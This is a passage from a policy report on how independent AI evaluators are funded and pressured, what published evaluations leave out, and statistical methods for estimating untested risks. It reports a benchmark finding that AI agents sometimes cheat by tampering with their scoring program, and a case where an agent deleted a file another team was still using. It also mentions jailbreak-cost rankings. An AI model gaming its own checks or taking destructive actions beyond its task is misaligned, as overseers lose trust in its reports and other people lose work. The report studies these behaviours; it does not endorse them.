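METR also published a more critical finding after Anthropic released a report on the risks of its models in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The dispute was partly about how Anthropic had described its progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public report said AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An evaluator with an ordinary account could not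 have discovered this difference between the public and private versions.

These publications are evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that evaluators with privileged access cannot criticize their hosts. METR criticized Anthropic in May, received more access, and criticized it again in November. The timing was also awkward for the company, because it was about to sell shares to the public and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently urged the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

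However, the estimate of twice the earlier speed may have been partly welcome. It embarrassed a company that was calling for slower progress, but investors might have liked it. METR's view of the early-warning threshold is better evidence of independence because it directly challenged Anthropic's safety judgment.

The redactions make it difficult for anyone else to check whether METR's conclusions were too harsh or too lenient, though they do not show that METR softened them. METR's estimate from test scores alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed them. Its researchers, unlike readers, could use the redacted evidence to help judge which figures were more plausible, and even they did not all agree. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made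 the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. It may have thought that records and interviews were enough, or it may have lacked time. Nothing suggests that METR was afraid to ask, but it is hard to study requests that evaluators never make.

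### Fees, free credits and future jobs

METR is funded by donations. It takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading developers. It estimated that it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. It could have paid for these itself with about 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it had recently raised over six months. It could not have bought access to OpenAI's internal records so easily, so access is probably a greater source of pressure on METR than free credits. A small university team might depend on both credits and access.

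Anthropic says an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criterion, but a team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and data depends on the company operationally for that project.

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and says it generally charges developers the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good result, but Apollo may still hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, exploring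 other ways to pay evaluators, and using standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a friendly evaluator.

They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may not want to offend it, and former employees may still have obligations to it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI when she left. She later sold her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. OpenAI has since told her informally that it would release her from the agreement.

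Barnes wrote that she could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. Signing the agreement probably had some effect, though, because she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information. In her experience, the main pressures against criticizing them were confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. A company might, for example, become a little less eager to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Her account is valuable because she has worked on both sides, but she does not identify a finding that anyone softened.

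Friendships can also create conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants would not be allowed to audit people they had lived with or dated, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. He is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything. But he wrote in September, and METR's reports in November showed that it could still publicly dispute the company's claims.

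There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI evaluator softening a report to win a contract or a job. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Suppose developers had pressed five evaluators to soften their findings, and each evaluator had a 10% chance of complaining publicly. The chance that none complained would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that developers had pressed five evaluators or none should, after hearing no complaints, be only about 63% confident that they had pressed none. Evaluators who soften their reports without being asked are even less likely to complain.

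### Looking alarmist or helping attackers

If an evaluator warns of a danger that never appears, officials and journalists may pay less attention next time. The wish to seem neutral, which Barnes described, could therefore make evaluators more cautious about alarming results. But caution can also be good science. Real uncertainty, for instance, could easily explain METR's wide range around its estimate for Anthropic. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI evaluators tone down a finding to avoid being called alarmist.

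Evaluators can also damage their reputations by sounding too reassuring. Barnes wrote that METR did not want people to believe it officially oversaw all the leading AI companies and would tell the public if anything worrying happened. That mistaken belief could make the companies look safer than they were.

Some evaluators worry that publishing their results could help attackers. Apollo Research starts every project at its highest level of secrecy, and staff must justify sharing the work more widely. This can protect the public from dangerous information, and it also protects Apollo from blame. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much each reason matters.

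*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI decided to publish the ranking although a criminal could use it to choose a target. But customers can use it to avoid the weakest model, and that model's developer has a strong reason to improve it.

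### Naming companies in negative results

Other researchers have been more willing than METR to compare companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The researchers worked from public documents, so no company could stop the comparison by withdrawing access. However, they could judge only what the companies had promised, not whether they had done it.

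Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, compares the behavior of the models themselves. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with each variant run five times. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

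Gray Swan is a security company with commercial ties to the developers it ranks. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. It also runs private contests for AI companies, in which participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a public contest Gray Swan announced in October 2026. Gray Swan had thanked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for co-sponsoring an earlier public contest.

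Gray Swan's ties to developers evidently did not stop it from publishing a very bad result about one of them. Its tracker includes Google's 62.8% cheating rate, even though Google DeepMind is a client and sponsor. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also have ties to Gray Swan, and this might look suspicious without the Google result.

The ties could still have subtler effects. A developer that works closely with Gray Swan may learn what kinds of cheating the company looks for and train its models to avoid them. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce its results. The tracker lists results for a model labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company apparently scores one of its own products alongside other companies' models.

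Gray Swan has an independence policy and says it publishes every result. If it does, it cannot hide a bad score, though it still chooses which tests to build.

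## What published evaluations leave out

The gaps in published evaluations only partly match what we would expect if outsiders avoided subjects for fear of bans, lawsuits, causing harm or losing access. Published evaluations are thin on child sexual abuse material, as expected. But some of the largest gaps are in subjects that pose very little risk to evaluators, and outsiders have published heavily on at least one subject that looks risky.

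### Seven kinds of social impact

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared what developers report about their models with what others publish. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about each of seven subjects. A 0 meant no mention, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 concrete results with little about the method, and a 3 enough detail to understand the test and put its results in context.

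Third-party evaluations scored 2.64 on average, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports. Much of the difference comes from subjects that developers skipped, since every omission scored 0. Each third-party paper was included because it covered one of the subjects, so it was unlikely to score 0 on that subject. The 61 developer reports that covered bias averaged about 2.1.

| Subject | Third-party results | Developer reports with nothing on it |
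|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 1,388 | 50% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 465 | 67% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 386 | 65% |
| Financial costs | 164 | 54% |
| Privacy | 162 | 83% |
| Environmental costs | 154 | 59% |
| Data and moderation labor | 0 | 92% |

Each third-party result is one model's evaluation in one source, so a leaderboard that ranks 50 models can add 50 results.

Sensitive content includes hate speech and targeted violence, so testing for it can easily break a chatbot's terms of service. It still accounts for just over half of all third-party results, so worry about losing accounts evidently did not keep outsiders away from it. The category is broad, and a test for rude language counts the same as an attempt to extract a threat, so the total doesn't indicate whether evaluators avoided the worst prompts. The researchers' search terms included "toxic" and "harm"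 but nothing specific to sexual content.

None of the published evaluations covered labor, meaning the working conditions of the people who label training data and moderate content. Reuel and colleagues attribute this gap to a lack of reliable methods and of information from developers. An outsider could interview some of the workers, but only the developer knows how many workers it used, in which countries and for which tasks. Environmental impacts are hard to study for a similar reason. According to interviews, some computing providers won't reveal a data center's zip code, which makes its emissions hard to estimate.

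Developers' own environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Difficulty does not explain the decline, since they had managed the reporting before. An employee of one developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that they downplayed bias in the current political climate. This restraint by developers about their own products leaves outsiders with less information to work from.

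American models received the most third-party attention, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' popularity. Their ten interviews were all with people from model developers, so the researchers did not ask outside evaluators whether fear had stopped them from testing. They also left out reports that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research had produced with developers, because those covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. Their collection of evaluations therefore can't show whether there is a gap in tests of dangerous capabilities.

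### Which platforms and languages auditors chose

Before chatbots became popular, most algorithm audits examined search engines, social media and advertising. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 of them. Twenty-nine looked for distortion, such as one-sided or false information, and 21 for discrimination. Only five examined exploitation, such as the misuse of personal data, and the other seven looked for simple errors. Thirty audits examined Google and eight examined Facebook. Bandy suggested that the legal difficulties of scraping might partly explain why so few audits covered social media.

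Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, extended the review to 176 studies published by the end of 2024. Google Search appeared in 67 of them, YouTube in 31, Twitter (now X) in 14, Facebook in 13 and TikTok in five. Instagram appeared in only one or two, despite its popularity.

Some of these figures are consistent with auditors avoiding legal risk. Instagram's owner pressed AlgorithmWatch to stop its project, but it also owns Facebook, which auditors studied far more often. TikTok had few audits even though it was in none of the disputes described earlier. Google Search works without an account, so it is easier to study and auditors have no account to lose. The counts alone can't separate the effects of those two advantages.

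About 75% of the studies examined English content. Five examined Mandarin, and none examined Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. Fear of breaking a platform's terms would not explain this pattern, because those terms normally apply to scraping in any language.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found that non-English prompts brought out harms in a current open-weight model that English benchmarks missed. Testers can run such a model on their own computers without risking an account, so that risk probably doesn't explain the omission. Gaikwad argues that benchmarks test for a fixed list of harms, so testers miss anything not on the list, however thorough they are.

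Urman and colleagues argue that unequal access can't explain why 100 of the 176 studies included the United States, because researchers everywhere can use these public platforms. Google is free to use, but an audit may also need servers, staff and months of funding, and unequal access to those could still be part of the explanation.

### Who controls the tests

Adan and colleagues separate control over an evaluation's design from control over the money, computing power and model access it needs. African teams controlled both in only two of the twelve African projects they examined, Uganda's Sunbird AI and South Africa's SAfriSenti, and the researchers rated only those two as highly independent. Teams that controlled only the design were rated "partial" at best. This link is partly true by definition, since the researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

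Wealth does not fully explain who gets this control. The researchers also examined three joint testing exercises by ten government institutes, and found that Kenya and Canada were the only members with no documented role in running models. Kenyan staff wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise, but the institutes leading it ran them. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so a published result in one of these languages may deserve less trust than an English one.

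Adan and colleagues did not examine legal protection, so their study doesn't show whether fear of reprisal limits evaluators more than lack of control over testing. But a team that cannot run its own tests may never reach the point of worrying about losing its account.

### Restraint and its rivals

The table lists seven gaps, each with a form of restraint that could have caused it, a rival explanation, and a comparison that could help tell the two explanations apart.

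| Gap | Restraint that would predict it | Rival explanation | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-in and personalized behavior | Fear of losing an account over false details or automation | Cost of building and running realistic accounts | Whether cheap tests that break the terms are rarer than expensive tests that obey them |
| Products of companies known to sue | Fear of a lawsuit like X's against CCDH | Loss of free or affordable data | Whether studies using volunteers' data, which need no paid access, also declined |
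| Sexual content | Criminal law on abuse images | No public benchmark, or search terms that miss the studies | Whether tests of lawful sexual text are equally scarce |
| Effects on vulnerable users | Refusal to expose people to harm | Difficulty of recruiting people and following them for months | Whether tests that involve no human subjects also leave these users out |
| Hazardous capabilities | Fear of spreading dangerous knowledge | Shortage of experts and difficulty of designing valid tests | A confidential count of tests that evaluators finished but did not publish |
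| Languages other than English | Little, since the penalties are mostly the same | Researchers' own languages, funding and lack of test data | Whether the gap is as wide for open-weight models |
| Data and moderation labor | Fear of offending developers | Information that only developers hold | Whether outsiders study the subject once developers disclose more |

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which analyzes 210 benchmarks, reports that safety evaluations rarely incorporate existing research on unequal harm to vulnerable groups. Concern for human subjects can't be the main reason, because running a benchmark does not expose a vulnerable person to a chatbot. That concern is still a good explanation for the lack of experiments on people in crisis.

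Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the gaps in published evaluations of hazardous capabilities. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes American plans for licensed evaluators that concentrate on catastrophic risk and give much less attention to everyday harms. The difficulty of testing is a more plausible cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the main gaps in evidence about AI reliability to the difficulty of evaluating systems well. Some failures may also appear only in real use. Secrecy matters too, since an evaluator may have tested for weapons knowledge and kept the result private.

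### Logged-in behavior, worked through

Urman and colleagues counted 87 studies that collected results without personalization, 48 that imitated particular kinds of user, and another 32 that recruited real people to help. Auditors did study personalized behavior, but less often than unpersonalized results.

Fear of the consequences could explain this gap. Tests that use invented users or automated data collection can break a platform's terms, and Gorijavolu and colleagues note that such tests may lead to account closures or lawsuits.

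Evaluators may also prefer the API because it avoids most of the work of opening accounts, giving each one a believable history, and getting software past CAPTCHAs (puzzles that block bots) and checks that recognize the auditor's device. Habit may reinforce this preference. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), access to web search changes what models produce, but evaluators often run and interpret benchmarks as if accuracy alone were enough. Draft government guidelines could entrench API testing if they rely on it.

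Comparing a cheap test that breaks a company's terms with an expensive one that doesn't could help show whether fear of breaking the terms or cost is the larger obstacle for researchers. Opening one account with a false age and typing ten questions costs almost nothing but violates OpenAI's terms. Paying 200 adults to type the same questions into their own accounts is expensive but involves no false details or automation. If cost is the larger obstacle, researchers should run the cheap test often and the expensive one seldom. If fear is, the cheap test should be rarer than its cost would suggest.

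The audit reviews allow a rough version of this comparison, but their counts point in opposite directions. In the later review, 48 studies imitated users and 32 recruited real ones, which suggests that cost mattered more than fear. In Bandy's earlier review, 16 studies recruited people and 12 used invented users. The two reviews defined their methods somewhat differently, and neither could count studies that researchers abandoned.

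Fear and cost can also stop the same team, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap each one explains. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 teams want to test logged-in behavior and 20 can afford to. Half of those 20, and half of the other 80, are willing to risk an account. Only 10 teams then run the test, so 90 tests are missing.

If the developer promises not to close accounts, the number of teams running the test rises from 10 to 20, which recovers 11% of the 90 missing tests. If a funder first pays every team's costs, 50 teams run the test, and the promise then brings in the other 50, or 56% of the original gap. Fear of losing accounts is equally common in both cases, but its apparent share of the gap depends on which obstacle is removed first. While most teams still can't afford the test, the lower figure is a better guide to what a promise would achieve.

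### How much restraint can explain

No published count gives restraint's overall share of the gaps, and a single percentage could mislead because the evidence for restraint is much stronger on some subjects than others. Restraint probably explains most of the missing independent tests for child sexual abuse material, since the McGill researchers and Thorn's engineer both gave legal reasons for holding back. It probably explains part of the missing work on X and on logged-in behavior, though costs and lost data also matter there. It explains little of the preference for English and almost none of the lack of attention to labor.

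Reviews of published work can underestimate how often evaluators hold back from testing, since these decisions often leave no record. But attributing every gap to fear would lead to the wrong remedies. If a developer promised not to sue, evaluators would still need money for an audit in Hindi, and outsiders still wouldn't know how many people labeled a model's training data or what they earned.

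## Measuring what was never tested

Abandoned tests leave so little trace that nobody can count them by reading papers. Asking the evaluators also has limits because, as Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out, a researcher may drop a project for several reasons at once and be unable to say how much each one mattered.

Researchers in other fields have found ways to estimate what people hide or what nobody has seen, and AI researchers could adapt most of them. But some of these methods fail when everyone avoids the same subject, which is when a good estimate would be most useful.

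### Anonymous surveys and list experiments

The simplest method is an anonymous survey, which could ask evaluators whether they decided against running a test in the past year that they were able to run, and whether they would have run it if no penalty were possible. Some people will answer such questions frankly. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports that more than a third of American scientists in one survey said they had abandoned plans on at least one research topic since January 2025 because they feared the consequences for their work or careers.

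Others may hide the truth, perhaps because they worry that a developer will find out what they said. A list experiment makes individual answers harder to trace. Suppose a survey lists four ordinary reasons for dropping a test: it cost too much, it took too long, another team published first, or the developer withdrew the model. A random half of the respondents see only these four, while the other half also see a fifth, that the developer might sue them or close their account. Everyone reports how many of the reasons have ever applied to them, but not which ones.

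If the average is 1.80 for the short list and 2.15 for the long one, the fifth reason accounts for the difference:

2.15 − 1.80 = 0.35.

About 35% of evaluators have therefore dropped a test because they feared the developer, although nobody can tell which ones. Anyone who sees the long list and answers "five" reveals that every reason on it applied, including that fear, so the ordinary reasons should include some that rarely apply.

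The main drawback of a list experiment is imprecision. Only half the respondents see the sensitive reason, and the ordinary reasons add noise to the answers. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculates that a list experiment would typically need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With the paper's typical figures for noise, a list experiment on 110 people, the number in the 2017 security survey, would give an estimate of 35% plus or minus 34 percentage points. A direct question would have a margin of about 9 points.

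A direct question can be precise and still wrong if people lie. But when Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with 30 years of list experiments, they found that dishonesty usually shifted the direct answers by less than 10 points. With 110 respondents, dishonesty would have to shift the direct answers by about 17 points before a list experiment became more accurate. Evaluators who fear a lawsuit may have more reason to lie than most people, but a direct question is still probably the better place to start.

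List experiments also assume that the extra reason does not change how people count the others. An evaluator who sees the legal reason might decide that cost was never the problem and leave it out. If one respondent in 20 did this, the estimate would be 5 percentage points too low.

A list experiment has already gone badly with academics. *Handle with Care* (Jerke, Johann and colleagues, 2020) used one in a survey of almost 16,000 academics in Austria, Germany and Switzerland to estimate how many had manipulated data. The estimate was −3.3%, which is impossible, while a direct question gave 1.5%. Chance could explain an estimate slightly below zero, but this one was also significantly lower than the direct figure. Jerke and colleagues doubted that such highly educated respondents had simply misunderstood the instructions.

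Researchers can reduce these problems by asking each person both kinds of question. According to *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013), this also lets them test the method's main assumptions. As in the 2017 survey, neither kind of question corrects for who chooses to respond.

### Asking developers for permission

In the 2017 permission experiment, companies said yes to academics far more often than to independent researchers. The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with AI developers. Gamero-Garrido's team randomly assigned companies to researchers, sent nearly identical emails and prepared standard answers to follow-up questions. A new version could vary the topic of the test as well as the person asking.

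Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team sends one request to each of 80 companies and gets these results.

| Who asks | Permission to test for unfair treatment | Permission to jailbreak a model for self-harm advice |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Independent researcher | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Professors get permission from 40% of companies and independent researchers from about 13%. The 27.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is probably real. The 17.5-point gap between the topics has a margin of about 19 points, so it could be chance. The team should also recruit several professors and several independent researchers, because otherwise one famous professor could account for much of the difference.

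There are few leading AI developers, so a sample of 80 would have to include smaller ones and companies that host other developers' models. Researchers might learn little about OpenAI or Google from their answers. Replies can also be slow. One approval in the 2017 experiment took eight months, and an AI developer might replace a model in that time.

The experiment measures how companies respond, which is only one influence on evaluators. A company might give permission to anyone who asks, but most evaluators might never ask because they assume it would refuse.

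### Before and after a lawsuit or a new rule

If a company sues a researcher, other researchers may stop studying its products. Analysts can estimate how many studies are lost by comparing the change in the number of studies of the company's platform after the lawsuit with the change for a similar platform over the same period.

In an invented example, studies of the affected platform fall from 40 a year to 22, while studies of the comparison platform fall from 30 to 27. The estimated effect is

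(22 − 40) − (27 − 30) = −18 + 3 = −15.

The lawsuit therefore seems to have reduced research on the affected platform by 15 studies a year. This estimate assumes that both platforms would have lost the same number of studies without the lawsuit, and that the lawsuit did not affect research on the comparison platform, though it easily could have. If four of the comparison platform's 27 studies came from researchers who had moved from the affected platform, it would otherwise have had 23, and the real reduction is 11 studies a year. If the lawsuit instead deterred research on both platforms, and the comparison platform lost two studies as a result, the real reduction is 17.

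The method also works less well when several things change at once. In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) found that the number of studies using Twitter data fell by 13% after the company began charging for access, after growing by a median of 25% a year. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate the same year it began charging, so the fall may reflect fear of being sued as well as cost. Murtfeldt and colleagues expect further decline, because many of the papers published in 2024 probably used data collected earlier.

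*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) had better conditions for measurement. In early 2025, US agencies began flagging grant documents that contained words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The study compared economics papers from American universities that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation with papers from universities that rely on it less. The share of abstracts that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the heavily reliant universities relative to the others.

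Several checks support the result. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2025, and comparisons between groups the policy should not have affected showed no significant change. The drop was about as large among papers that did not mention the foundation's funding, which suggests that economists were protecting their future prospects. When the researchers compared economists' papers with the same economists' earlier work, the drop was 4.6 points and less certain.

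Economists usually post papers before peer review, so a change in their behavior shows up quickly. AI researchers often do the same, which would make a similar study practical. But Rohner and colleagues could not tell how much economists were already censoring themselves before 2025. The same problem arises with an AI developer that has always banned jailbreaking, because there is no earlier period without the ban to use for comparison.

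### Estimating unseen flaws from overlap

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for flaws. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes its use in software, where several inspectors check the same document. The less their findings overlap, the more defects probably remain unfound.

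Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds 60 flaws in a chatbot, a second team finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, its 50 are a third of the total:

60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150.

Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different flaws, so about 60 remain unseen.

Now suppose that neither team tests for self-harm advice because both fear losing their accounts, and that this area contains 100 more flaws. The teams still find 60 and 50, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 150. But the true total is 250, and 160 flaws remain undiscovered. The estimate would be the same even if the untested area contained 1,000 flaws.

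The method fails here because it assumes each team has some chance of finding every flaw. It also assumes the teams work independently. If they borrow each other's prompts and the overlap rises to 30, the estimate falls to 100. If they specialize in different subjects and the overlap drops to 10, the estimate rises to 300.

Researchers sometimes abandon the method for this reason. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a database of aviation accidents, reports dropping a plan to compare the database with two other lists to estimate how many accidents it was missing. The database already contained copies of both lists, so the overlap would have been meaningless.

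Adding teams helps somewhat. The 2014 software paper says a suitable estimate needs at least four inspectors. Researchers can also allow for known differences between lists, as *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) does for lists that mostly cover people from different regions. Evaluators could similarly calculate overlap separately for each subject. But no calculation can make up for a subject that nobody tests. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) warns that models with different assumptions can fit the same data equally well yet give very different totals. It advises against publishing any estimate when no suitable assumption is available.

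A related method estimates the chance that the next run of a test will reveal a new kind of failure. The classic version, called Good-Turing estimation, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 500 runs produce ten kinds of failure that each appear once, the chance is about 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this idea to conditions that a machine learning system may encounter in use but has rarely or never encountered in testing.

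*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that gives an upper limit on this chance. Testers can check the limit after every run and stop whenever it is low enough, and the guarantee still holds. The researchers tried it on records of people using AI coding agents.

The limit applies to a sample of real use, or to a sample that differs from real use in a known way. It does not cover tasks that the testers leave out, but they can allow for those tasks if they know how common they are. Let *u* be the upper limit for the tasks they tested and *w* the share of real use that they left out. In the worst case, every omitted task produces a new failure, so the overall chance is at most

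(1 − *w*)*u* + *w*.

If the system fails on at most 2% of tested uses and the omitted tasks make up 1% of all use, the overall failure rate is at most about 3%, even if every omitted task fails. This limit doesn't measure how serious the failures would be, and a rare failure could still be fatal. Outside evaluators also seldom know what share of use the omitted tasks make up.

### Internal tests, incidents and court documents

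Another approach is to compare what outsiders have found with what the developer already knows. In a hypothetical example, a developer's own tests find 20 serious flaws in coding and 20 in conversations about self-harm. Outsiders have published 15 of the coding flaws but only three of the self-harm flaws. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, outsiders are probably testing self-harm much less, or withholding what they find.

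Reuel and colleagues compared developers' published reports with outside studies, but this method also needs developers' unpublished results. Evaluators working inside a company could make the comparison and publish only the totals for each subject, if their contract allowed it. The method misses any subject that the developer also avoids, such as child sexual abuse material.

Incident records show some of the harm that tests failed to prevent. When *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) appeared, the AI Incident Database contained 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor contained 9,218. The two define incidents slightly differently, and the OECD's filters pick up some stories that do not describe a single incident. A subject with many incidents and few outside tests would deserve a closer look.

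*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) similarly compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors. It matched them by type of risk, so a match did not mean that the company had described the incident adequately. Comparing incidents with evaluations would present the same problem, since one shallow privacy test could seem to cover every privacy incident. The paper also notes that incident databases depend on the media, so they miss unreported harm and overrepresent cases involving large, English-speaking companies. They may also miss harm in private conversations because journalists never learn of it.

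Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, some of which become public. These documents may show that the company knew about a flaw that no outsider had reported, or that it discussed how to respond to a researcher. But they cover only the harms that someone sued over, often years later, and the parties choose which documents to put before the court.

### A confidential register of declined tests

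Evaluators could also record the tests they decide not to run. Each entry would describe the test, the system, the reason for declining, and whether the evaluator would run the test if there were no penalty for doing so. A trusted organization, such as a university, would collect the entries and publish only totals.

It would be best to ask evaluators to register their plans before they start. Otherwise, someone who wants developers to change their rules could easily list tests she never seriously intended to run. Registration also shows how many planned tests went ahead, which a list of refusals can't.

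Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators register 200 planned tests. A year later they have run 120 and dropped 80, 30 of them because of legal risks or possible account bans. Those concerns stopped 15% of the planned tests. But several evaluators may have dropped the same test, so those 30 might include only 12 different tests. If other evaluators ran five of the 12, seven have still not been run.

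The register would miss tests that evaluators rule out before making a plan, and the most cautious people might not join. The field is also small enough that readers could easily guess who wrote an entry, and a developer could use a leaked plan to prepare for a test. A court or legislature might demand the records, as a House subcommittee did with the Stanford Internet Observatory's. The organization could reduce these risks by deleting names early and withholding any total based on only a few people.

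### Scoring companies' promises to researchers

The group disclose.io has a scale for grading companies' published policies on security research. Companies with no way to report a flaw are at the bottom, and those near the top promise legal protection to people who follow the rules. A similar scale for AI evaluation could give one point for each of these protections:

- a promise not to sue good-faith testers
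- a promise not to close their accounts
- coverage of harmful outputs and bias as well as security flaws
- protection without advance approval
- freedom to publish after a fixed time
- an appeal to someone outside the company

For example, a developer that offers the first, third, fourth and fifth protections would score 4, and one that offers only the first two would score 2. But an evaluator who mainly fears losing her account would be safer with the lower-scoring developer, because only that developer offers the second protection. A survey could show which protections matter most to evaluators, and the score could then give those more weight.

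A score is also based on what a company has written, which may differ from what it does. In the 2017 experiment, companies with a published disclosure policy gave permission somewhat more often than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The score would be more convincing if someone also tracked how often each company closed testers' accounts.

### What exists so far and where to start

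Researchers have made only a few of these measurements on AI evaluators or their tests.

| Measurement | Made for AI evaluation? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of evaluations by subject | Yes | Reuel and colleagues |
| Comparison of companies' policies | Yes, but apparently not as a regularly updated score | The 2024 safe harbor paper's review of seven companies |
| Estimate of unseen failures | Yes, for AI systems, but apparently not from the overlap between independent teams | Li and colleagues |
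| Survey about abandoned tests | No well-known example | The 2017 survey of security researchers |
| List experiment | No well-known example | Jerke and colleagues, on academics |
| Permission experiment | No well-known example | The 2017 experiment with technology companies |
| Before-and-after study with a comparison group | No well-known example | Rohner and colleagues, on economists |
| Register of declined tests | No well-known example | Registries of clinical trials, which list trials before they start |

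An anonymous survey with direct questions would be a sensible first step because it is cheap and even a rough figure would be new. Meanwhile, a dozen evaluation organizations could start a register, and someone could score the main developers' policies twice a year. Regular scores would show when a policy changed, which researchers would need to know for a before-and-after study. The permission experiment could follow once enough researchers were willing to put their names on the requests.

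These measurements are more useful together. Suppose a developer promises not to close good-faith testers' accounts, and over the next year register entries that mention its bans fall from 30 to 10. If published tests of its logged-in product also rose from 5 to 12, while tests of a rival's product stayed at 6, that would be good evidence that fear of bans had been holding evaluators back. If published tests of its product stayed at 5, a shortage of money or staff would be a more likely obstacle.

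Capture-recapture should have a smaller role. It can help estimate how many flaws remain in subjects that several teams test, as long as the estimate comes with a list of the subjects none of them tested.

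## Legal protection, delegated testing and declared exclusions

A remedy helps only if it removes the evaluator's reason for declining a test. A company's promise not to sue does little for an evaluator who fears losing their account, and it cannot legalize a test that would be a crime.

### What a company can promise

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out two draft promises for developers to adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not take or threaten legal action against anyone who tests in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It would give up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, treat the testing as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

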